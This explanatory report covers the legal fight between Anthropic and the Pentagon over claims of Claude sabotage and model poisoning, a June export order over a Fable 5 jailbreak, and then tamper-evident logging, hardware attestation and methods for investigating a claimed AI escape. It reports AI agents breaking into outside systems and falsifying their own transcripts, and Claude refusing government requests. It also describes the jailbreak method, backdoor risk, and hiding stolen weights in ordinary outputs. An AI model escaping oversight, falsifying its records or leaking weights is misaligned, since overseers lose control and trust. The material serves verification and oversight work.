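Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard one of the two lawsuits over the Pentagon's action, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out its history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might pick a target and attack it without a person's approval.

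In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do in surveillance.

The Pentagon's objection was understandable, because a commander would not want to learn during an operation that a supplier disapproves of it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had offered to make exceptions, but only if officials called in real time to ask.

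On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

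On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes, a 2010 military procurement law and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to designations under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

An early analysis in Lawfare found only one publicly reported use of either statute. It concluded that the government had some real concerns about Claude's reliability, but that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

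### The claim that Anthropic might sabotage Claude

Michael also wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment, a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He described Claude as a black box controlled by "a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

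Anthropic answered with sworn descriptions of how the Pentagon runs Claude, and the government did not dispute them. A copy of the model on the Pentagon's systems does not change by itself. Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To change anything, the company would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before deciding whether to install it.

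The claim then narrowed quickly. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael still said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or switch it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers eventually told the court that Anthropic's real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon).

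The government's remaining fear was *model poisoning*, meaning that Anthropic might train a hidden flaw into a future version of Claude. This is harder to dismiss, because testers can miss a flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances. But any AI supplier could plant such a flaw, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other models of its kind. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on its distrust of the company.

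The government gave several reasons for its distrust. Anthropic had insisted on its restrictions and had criticised the Pentagon's position in the press while the two sides were still negotiating. The government also cited two incidents:

- In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Judge Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice.
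- An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a software supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

These incidents give a military customer some reason to worry about refusals and arguments, but they are very weak evidence that a supplier would secretly corrupt its own product.

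### Judge Lin's finding of pretext

On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2010 law. In her opinion, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she wrote that Trump's order would stop even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier. The government appealed a week later but did not ask for an emergency stay.

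On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond, and that the designation was illegal under the 2010 law. She rejected the argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with some claims against individual agencies.

Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon's reasons "appear pretextual". Her evidence was mostly about what officials did before and after they announced the designation:

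- **The decision came before the assessment.** Michael dated his memo one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The only earlier document supporting the designation was a contractor's report from 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and it contained no evidence of the alleged risks.
- **Officials still wanted to work with Anthropic.** On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". By April several agencies were discussing or reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model.
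- **The explanation changed.** The government began with a warning about interference during operations and ended with one about poisoned updates.
- **The measures went well beyond the stated danger.** The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.
- **Officials skipped required steps.** They told Congress that no milder measure was available without describing any they had considered. The risk assessment also came from Michael's office instead of the intelligence under secretary's, as the rules required. Michael said a reorganisation had given his office that job.

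The late assessment doesn't prove bad faith, because Hegseth might have formed a sincere fear before anyone wrote it down. But when he met Anthropic's representatives on 24 February, he said nothing about its models being unsafe or open to tampering.

Judge Lin, like Rozenshtein, saw a contradiction in the threat to use the Defense Production Act. The threat does not clearly involve one, because a supplier can be both essential and dangerous, particularly if the military depends on a product whose maker restricts its use, but forcing a suspected saboteur to supply software would make little sense.

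Michael's email is more damaging. The government argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the Pentagon's rights under its contract. If so, a new contract would not have reduced the danger, and Michael had no good reason to pursue one.

The government's lawyers read the continued talks differently. They argued that officials would have stopped negotiating after Amodei's public statements if they had wanted to punish Anthropic for its speech. They also said the Pentagon would have reached the same view of the risk if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking publicly. Judge Lin thought the government was negotiating cordially in private while publicly punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She pointed out that nobody at the Pentagon had called the restrictions a security risk in the roughly two years they had been in place.

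### How much the judge deferred

Government lawyers argued that the court's review should be "most deferential" because predicting supply-chain risk was the Pentagon's speciality. Judge Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she thought officials must still be able to state some basis for a prediction. Even assuming "maximum deference", she found no such basis for the prediction of sabotage.

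She also drew on a 2019 Supreme Court ruling that agencies must give genuine reasons for important decisions, because accepting invented reasons would leave courts with nothing real to review. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. He would not answer yes or no.

Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer, who works at the America First Policy Institute and had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, agreed that invoking "national security" should not end a court's review. But he thought Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier,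 which Judge Lin had said it was free to do, but it doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result

In the second case, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's choice of AI during an active conflict. But it agreed to hear the case quickly. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order a victory for military readiness and said the armed forces needed "full access" to any Anthropic models built into their sensitive systems.

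Two of the three judges seemed sympathetic to the Pentagon when they heard arguments on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September, over a dissent by Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson. Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. The disagreement about the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

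The majority could reach this result without finding that Anthropic meant any harm, partly because the two statutes differ. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law refers to "any person" and includes anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean operating or controlling something with skill, so Anthropic's motive did not matter.

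Henderson thought Congress was concerned with deception by hostile actors. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor is a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon finds too restrictive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

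The majority was right that a refusal during a battle can endanger soldiers whatever the supplier's motives. But a supplier that openly lists what its product won't do, unlike a saboteur, gives its customer a chance to buy something else. Henderson's reading accounts better for that difference.

The two courts also disagreed about free speech, and the wording of the statutes can't explain that disagreement. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Hegseth's announcement supports both readings, because he attacked the company's "arrogance" and rhetoric but also accused it of seeking a veto over military operations. Judge Lin had more evidence of retaliation, since her case included Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's order to contractors.

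The majority deferred to officials far more than Judge Lin did. It concluded that the president and the defense secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The D.C. Circuit's ruling would be very helpful to someone using AI danger as a pretext. The Pentagon first warned of sabotage, which it could not substantiate. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, it did not have to, because Anthropic's open restrictions were enough to satisfy the law. When a law is read that broadly, a court can uphold an order without deciding whether the government's alarming claim was true.

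The ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and they had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects them to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

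At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreigners' access to two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied. Its other models stayed available.

Amazon, whose warning about a jailbreak had prompted the order, develops its own models, so it had a possible motive to hurt a competitor. But *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which Anthropic filed in the supply-chain case, lists Amazon's cloud business as one of two publicly held or publicly owned companies with a stake of 10% or more in Anthropic. A large shareholder would usually lose money if its false report got its investment banned, which makes the warning somewhat more credible.

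Most of the public detail about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only "verbal evidence". As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. This could get around a safeguard because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it.

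Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The company distinguished the technique from a *universal* jailbreak, which would broadly unlock a model's hacking abilities. Testers from the US and British governments and private organisations had worked with the company for thousands of hours in total, and it said none had found a universal jailbreak.

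Anthropic had an interest in making the problem sound small. It was also answering a report that it only believed was the basis for the order, so officials might have known more. Its comparison with other models is the easiest part of its defence to test, because someone with the same code could check which flaws GPT-5.5 finds in it. Even if the comparison held for those flaws, Fable might find more serious ones in other code.

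Officials had some reason to worry. If Fable could find serious software flaws as well as Anthropic said Mythos Preview could, a gap in its safeguards might matter a great deal. Anthropic also admitted that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible and that someone would likely find a universal jailbreak eventually. Pausing the models while experts checked the report was therefore defensible.

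The government's secrecy is harder to defend. Soon after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly issued the order, Just Security wrote that officials had not published its text, its legal basis or the reason for it. No earlier private export letter from the department had covered every foreigner in the world. Officials could have explained what kind of danger they had found and what Anthropic needed to do about it without revealing the exact prompts.

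Some people suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic because of the February dispute. A second action against the same company within four months is a reason to ask, but it is weak evidence of pretext by itself. Amazon's warning could explain the timing without pretext, and nothing known about the June order resembles the emails and late paperwork that Judge Lin found in the Pentagon case. But those documents came out only because Anthropic sued, so the lack of similar evidence about June does little to rule out pretext.

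The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The centre has technical expertise that a judge lacks. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had reportedly issued the order, so its testing was not an independent check. Lifting the order also does not show that the original fear was baseless, since a developer can strengthen its safeguards while a model is offline.

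Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe model releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, and that this order did not meet that standard.

### How the two cases compare

| | Supply-chain designation | June export order |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed danger | Anthropic might sabotage Claude | Users could get past Fable 5's safeguards |
| Evidence Anthropic saw at first | A notice of the decision, without the risk assessment behind it | A letter without details, and verbal evidence |
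| First check on the claim | A court injunction after 27 days | Testing by the government's own AI centre, with the order lifted after 18 days |
| Effect in the meantime | Agencies began dropping Claude, and contractors reconsidered using it | Both models went offline for all customers |

Officials showed little evidence at first in either case, but lawsuits forced only the Pentagon to produce its records. Anthropic did not receive the formal determination under the 2018 law until 19 March, 16 days after Hegseth made it. The government then filed its full record for Judge Lin's case on the public docket, which suggests that secrecy had not been necessary. Once people who understood Claude could answer the Pentagon's main technical claim, they refuted it within days.

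Judge Lin's injunction came quickly for a federal lawsuit, but it still took longer than the entire June suspension. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the June order and little prospect of court review under the export-control law, so it had little chance of stopping the order before it took effect, even if its account of the jailbreak was completely right.

A slow check on government action can be expensive for the company targeted. Anthropic estimated that the February measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. The government replied that the company's revenue had grown in the spring. Judge Lin gave that little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then.

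Neither action gave the government Anthropic's weights or compute. In June officials gained the power to keep two models switched off, but not to use them. The designation gave officials even less direct control.

The designation could still put pressure on Anthropic. Hegseth had threatened to impose it to make the company accept unrestricted military use, and Michael sent Anthropic new contract language the day after the designation became formal. Judge Lin thought the record plausibly showed that the government would have "quietly made a deal" after publicly punishing Anthropic. If Anthropic had signed that week, the Pentagon might have gained the control it wanted before any judge had examined the claim of sabotage.

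## Tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation as evidence

Anthropic could answer the Pentagon's sabotage claim quickly because the government did not dispute how the military ran Claude. But after an alleged AI escape, the developer and the government might accuse each other of altering the records. Two techniques could help an outsider decide whom to believe. A *tamper-evident log* lets anyone who holds an earlier fingerprint of it detect later changes or deletions. *Hardware attestation* is a signed statement from a chip about which software it is running.

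### From a fingerprint to a hash chain

A *hash function* turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called a *hash*. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns a one-line message or a terabyte of model weights into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a file's hash works as its fingerprint.

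Suppose a developer logs every action an AI agent takes, one entry per action. Hashing each entry separately would not help much, because a forger who removed an entry could remove its hash too. A *hash chain* solves this by hashing each entry together with the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

In a hash-chained log, the final hash depends on every entry and on their order. If someone alters the second entry, its hash and every later hash change. Anyone who recorded the final hash before the alteration can recompute the chain and see that the new final hash is different.

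Confirming an entry in a long hash chain is slow because it means working through all the later entries. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) considers a log of 80 million events. Proving that the log contained a particular event might take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with the paper's own design, which arranges the hashes in a tree.

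### Eight entries and three hashes

The tree is a version of the *Merkle tree*, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. If a log has eight entries with hashes A to H, the logging software hashes A and B together to get AB, and does the same for the other pairs. It then hashes AB with CD to get ABCD, and EF with GH to get EFGH. Finally, it hashes ABCD and EFGH together to get the *root*.

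```
                root
            /          \
        ABCD            EFGH
       /    \          /    \
     AB      CD      EF      GH
    /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
   A    B  C    D  E    F  G    H
```

The root is a fingerprint of the whole log. Suppose an investigator already holds it, and the developer gives her entry 3, a command that an agent sent to a hospital's server. To prove that the entry is genuine, the developer also gives her three hashes: D, AB and EFGH. She can then do the rest herself:

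1. She hashes entry 3 to get C.
2. She hashes C with D to get CD.
3. She hashes AB with CD to get ABCD.
4. She hashes ABCD with EFGH and compares the result with her root.

If they match, entry 3 was in the log when the developer made the root, and nobody has changed it since. She has not seen the other seven entries, which might contain customers' data or trade secrets. The three hashes are called an *inclusion proof*.

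The proof contains one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A log with eight (2³) entries therefore needs three hashes per proof, and a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs twenty. With SHA-256, twenty hashes take up 640 bytes.

### Signed tree heads and outside witnesses

Merkle trees already help protect web browsing. A browser uses a digital certificate to check that it has reached a real bank and not an impostor, but a careless or hacked issuer could give the impostor a certificate too. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe public logs of these certificates in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. A bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

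The operator of such a log regularly publishes a *signed tree head*, which contains the root, the number of entries and the time. Because of the signature, the operator can't plausibly deny having published that root.

A properly kept log only grows, so each new tree should contain all the old entries unchanged. An outsider can check this with a *consistency proof*. Suppose the log above published a tree head when it had six entries, so its root was the hash of ABCD and EF. After two more entries arrive, the operator supplies ABCD, EF and GH. The outsider hashes ABCD with EF and should get the old root. She then hashes EF with GH, hashes ABCD with the result, and should get the new root. If somebody had changed any of the first six entries after the first tree head was published, no set of hashes would pass both checks. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21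 hashes.

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show them to different people. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not prevent this. Crosby and Wallach propose that people who receive a signed root immediately pass it on to several outside auditors, who compare the roots they receive. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries would prove that the operator had cheated.

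At least one of these auditors has to be incorruptible. An AI developer could choose outside *witnesses* that are unlikely to conspire with it or with each other, such as a foreign university and a rival company. The witnesses would hold only tree heads, so the developer would not have to trust them with its secrets.

### Why the fingerprints must leave before the incident

In the invented data centre example, officials take over the servers on the first night. If they also get the key that signs the log, they can delete any entries that embarrass them, build a new tree and sign the new root. The new log would pass every internal check. Only someone outside the building with an older root could show that the officials had changed the log. A developer that wanted to hide its own staff's instructions to the model could rewrite the log in the same way.

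The more often witnesses receive the log's root hashes, the less of the log a forger can rewrite undetected. If witnesses receive one every ten minutes and the officials arrive at midnight, the officials can alter only about the last ten minutes of entries without detection. Crosby and Wallach warn that an operator who knows nobody will check a new entry can change it undetected.

If a log's root hash is sent outside the organization only after the alarm, it protects the records only from then on. For example, a hash of OpenAI's copy of its agents' message board could show that nobody changed the copy later, but not that agents hadn't altered the board before OpenAI copied it.

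Witnesses also can't restore a log that somebody has destroyed, but they would know how many entries it had, because each tree head includes that number. The outside researchers who studied OpenAI's July incident had to estimate from a sample how much of the record was missing. With a trustworthy tree head, they could have counted the missing entries. To preserve the entries themselves, the developer would need to store copies with someone else.

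Privacy rules may require a developer to delete customers' conversations eventually. Crosby and Wallach describe an extension to tamper-evident logs that lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

Tamper-evident logging takes little computing power. A 2009 prototype recorded 1,750 events per second on a single processor core. At that speed, it could have recorded the roughly 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log of the July intrusion in about ten seconds. A developer with millions of users would need to record far more events but would also have far more computers to do it.

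### What a log cannot show

A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as reliably as true ones. Crosby and Wallach point out that a malicious user could insert garbage, and their system guarantees only that nobody can secretly change it afterwards. If OpenAI had kept such a log in July, the log would have preserved the entries that agents falsified in their own transcripts. Someone preparing an invented escape could write false entries in advance, with convincing timestamps. Investigators therefore need to compare the log with records that other people kept, and developers should record an agent's actions with software that the agent can't control.

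A log also can't show that it is complete, because an engineer could run the model on a machine that isn't connected to the logging system. Certificate Transparency reduces this problem by giving people a reason to log. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp as a receipt, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates without one.

An AI developer could copy this idea by having its systems refuse any agent action that lacks a receipt from the log. This would work for actions that pass through those systems, but a model that found another way out, as OpenAI's did, might leave no entry.

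Finally, the log can't show who was behind an instruction. Even if it shows that the instruction came from a particular engineer's account, someone else could have stolen her password, or her manager could have told her in person what to type.

### How hardware attestation works

Attestation can help an investigator check whether the program that wrote a log was the real one. It is part of *confidential computing*, a set of hardware features that protect a program and its data even from the server's owner.

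Most large AI models run on *GPUs*, chips that do many calculations at once, and NVIDIA is the best-known maker. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, explains how attestation works on its GPUs:

1. NVIDIA builds a unique secret key into each chip. It also issues a certificate for that key, which a chain of further certificates links to NVIDIA's own root certificate.
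2. When the chip starts, it checks and hashes its *firmware*, the low-level software that controls it. These hashes are called *measurements*. The chip combines some of them with its built-in secret to make a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
3. A *verifier*, the program that checks the chip, asks for a report. The chip returns a signed list of measurements.
4. The verifier checks the certificates and the signature, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates. It then compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. If any of them differ, the chip is not in the expected state.

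The verifier also sends a random number with its request, and the chip has to include that number in the report. This stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.

A successful attestation check shows that the chip is genuine and started with approved firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the check can establish, including the driver and firmware versions, whether the chip started securely and whether its debugging features are off. Nothing on the list identifies the AI model, the prompts or the output, which an investigator would also want to know.

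The server's main processor can provide evidence about some of the software running on it. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected programs across many servers, combines the GPU's report with a processor report that covers the operating system and the program a customer has installed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a similar combination on a newer generation of NVIDIA chips, where the GPU releases the keys for a protected session only after the checks succeed.

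If the measured program also checked the hash of the weights before loading them, the combined report could connect a machine to a particular model. Prompts arrive after the measurement, so they would still need a log. A developer could put the logging software inside the measured program and have it record each prompt before passing it to the model, which would make it harder for staff to leave prompts out. However, the measurement only describes the software when it was loaded, so it would not show whether someone exploited a bug in it later.

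### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025, researchers published three cheap attacks on the processors that confidential computing relies on. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, announced Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the other two, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

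| Attack | Cost of equipment | Guarantee it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | That data stays secret on servers using Intel's SGX or AMD's SEV protection |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | That an SGX attestation report comes from a genuine protected program |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | That data and attestation keys stay secret on newer Intel and AMD systems, and that NVIDIA GPU attestation relying on them is sound |

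All three attacks require physical access to the server. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop such attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the newest attack did not change the company's position. Intel (2025) advises people who rely on these reports to understand how well the machine is physically protected.

That is reasonable advice for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly fears remote hackers. In a dispute over an AI escape, the people with physical access may be the suspects. The data centre's operator has that access before the incident, and the officials in the invented example have it afterwards. Either could use a stolen attestation key to sign a report about software the machine never ran.

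Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, explains that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is in authorised hands or an attacker has extracted it. Reports that an outside verifier collected before a takeover are therefore better evidence than reports the officials produce later. Even those earlier reports would not clear the operator, who could have stolen a key months earlier.

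Attestation has another weakness that doesn't depend on stolen keys. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a user's computer can check a genuine server and then unknowingly send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real products, including Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately.

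The protocol confirms which software a server runs but not where the server is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes the same limit in NVIDIA's GPU attestation. An attestation report alone therefore can't show whether a model is running in its developer's data centre or on somebody else's machine.

### Verifying what a data centre is running

Researchers have also studied how governments could check what a whole data centre does with its chips. Much of this work goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed a way to enforce domestic and international rules on training large models.

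In Shavit's system, each chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps a *training transcript*, which includes the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check whether training according to the transcript would have produced the saved weights. Governments also track chip sales so that nobody can secretly stockpile them.

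This could provide good evidence of what a developer had trained. It would provide little evidence about an escape because, as Shavit acknowledges, anyone with the finished weights can copy them undetectably and may be able to run them on consumer chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses *compute accounting*, in which a data centre records what its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours are left for anything forbidden. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If a verifier can confirm what 7.1 million of them were used for, only 100,000 are unaccounted for. An official's claim that a rogue model had secretly used 5,000 of those chips for a week during that period could not be true, because that would take 840,000 chip-hours.

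A verifier might confirm the records by rerunning some of the declared work in another data centre. Both sides would have to trust that data centre with their secrets, which the paper gives as one reason this kind of verification is difficult.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also considers evidence from outside the chips. A data centre's power use may reveal whether it is training a model or serving customers. Cameras could show whether someone has tampered with the chips, and inspectors could check the building against its plans for hidden rooms. Satellite images might reveal undeclared sites, though probably not those underwater or otherwise well hidden. Camera footage might also help after a seizure, because the attacks of 2025 required someone to handle the server.

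*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) contains the proposal most relevant to an escape. A device on every line that carries data into or out of a data centre would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to an outside verifier. The operator would store the traffic itself and produce any part of it on request. Both sides could observe what the device does, so neither would have to trust the other's processors.

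The verifier could check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Random checks would probably miss a single false record among millions. But investigators of a claimed escape would know roughly when it was supposed to have happened, so they could ask for all the traffic from that hour.

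If somebody openly sent out a terabyte of weights, the hashes would commit the operator to a record of the transfer. But a careful thief might hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even with strict checking, each *token* (a word or part of a word) could hide about a tenth of a bit. A data centre with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could then leak 40 million bits per second. At that rate, leaking a terabyte (eight trillion bits) would take a little over two days. This is a worst case in which the thief controls everything the data centre produces.

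Nobody has yet tested the complete design on real hardware. The design also assumes that data can leave only through the monitored lines, so it would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

### What is in use and who holds the keys

Attestation for AI chips is already commercially available. Google and NVIDIA offer confidential GPUs to cloud customers, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. In November 2026, Google announced its first confidential system using TPUs, its own AI chips. That system relies on AMD processors for its protected environment. Important security details were still unpublished.

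Trusting attestation from NVIDIA's GPUs mostly means trusting NVIDIA. It issues the chips' certificates and, according to its *Architecture Overview*, also publishes the reference values and runs the verification and revocation services. Customers can run a verifier on their own computers, but they still compare the results with NVIDIA's values. Intel offers a service that checks Intel processors and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA.

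A developer in a dispute with the US government might worry about depending on a single American company, NVIDIA, which officials could pressure. If NVIDIA certified a false key, the key could pass the usual checks. There is no evidence that this has happened.

NVIDIA collects the network address and unique identity of each GPU that uses its attestation service. This creates a record outside the data centre that officials who took over the site could not rewrite. It could help show that a particular chip had requested a check from an unexpected network, though a network address is only a rough guide to location.

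OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a standard called Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. It keeps a model's weights encrypted until a server proves that it meets the developer's conditions. A program called a *key broker* checks the server's attestation report and releases the decryption key. If the broker kept a tamper-evident log of every release, investigators would have a list of the machines that could have unlocked the weights. The list would not identify anyone who copied the weights after a server decrypted them.

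The standard is still a developer preview. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE says it has run the process on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. But the public demonstration uses made-up evidence, and its 91 tests check only the code's logic.

### Testing a claimed escape

An official who announces that a model has escaped could mean that it is breaking into outside systems while still running on the developer's chips, as OpenAI's models did in July, or that a copy of its weights is running somewhere else. The developer can end the first kind of escape by stopping the model, but it may have no way to stop a copy.

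For the first kind, five sets of records would do most to separate the possibilities.

| Record | True escape | Invented | Provoked | Misattributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' own logs | A break-in | No break-in | A break-in | A break-in |
| Cloud and network companies' traffic records | Matching connections from the model's machines | No matching connections | Matching connections from the model's machines | Connections from elsewhere, or from a system that people were directing |
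| Log of the model's actions | The model took the steps | No such steps, or forged ones | The model took the steps | No such steps, or steps that people ordered |
| Instructions, permissions and files the model received | An ordinary task | Nothing that fits the story | A hidden set-up that led to the break-in | People choosing targets and approving steps |
| Earlier drafts and trial runs | No rehearsals | Possibly drafts of the forged records | Possibly repeated attempts to get the same behaviour | Possibly people planning the attack |

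Victims, cloud companies and network companies hold the first two sets of records, so investigators may be able to get them even if the developer and the government both refuse to cooperate. Those records could show that an escape was invented, and in many cases that it was misattributed, but not that someone provoked it.

Early fingerprints would help most in detecting a provoked escape, because investigators would need the developer's records to do it. Suppose the hospitals' logs show a break-in at 7:40 p.m. and traffic records trace it to the developer's data centre. The officials who now hold the servers release a log in which the model chooses the hospitals by itself. Outside witnesses have a tree head from 7:50 p.m. that gives a count of 412,000 entries, but the officials have handed over only 409,000.

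The investigators would know that 3,000 entries were missing and could use the tree to show where. Those entries might contain the instructions that sent the model to the hospitals. The officials could claim that a disk had failed, but they could not fill the gaps with forged entries, because these would not match the root.

If the officials produced everything, the investigators would look at what the model received before 7:40 p.m. A hospital password that someone placed in the model's files that afternoon would point to a provoked incident. An ordinary programming task with no reference to hospitals would make a true escape more likely. Attestation reports from before the takeover could add some confidence that the approved logging program had been running.

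The same records could reveal exaggeration. If engineers sent a stop command at 7:52 p.m. and the model's last action was at 7:53 p.m., the operators were able to stop it promptly, even if the government later claimed they had lost control. If the model had kept acting for another hour, the records would support that claim.

If someone claims that a model's weights were copied outside the developer's systems, investigators would look for a large outgoing transfer or a decryption key sent to an unfamiliar machine. The best evidence would be the copy itself, which would be the same file if its hash matched that of the developer's weights. A different hash would prove little, because changing a single number in the weights changes the hash completely. Even a match would not show whether the model had copied itself or an employee had stolen the weights.

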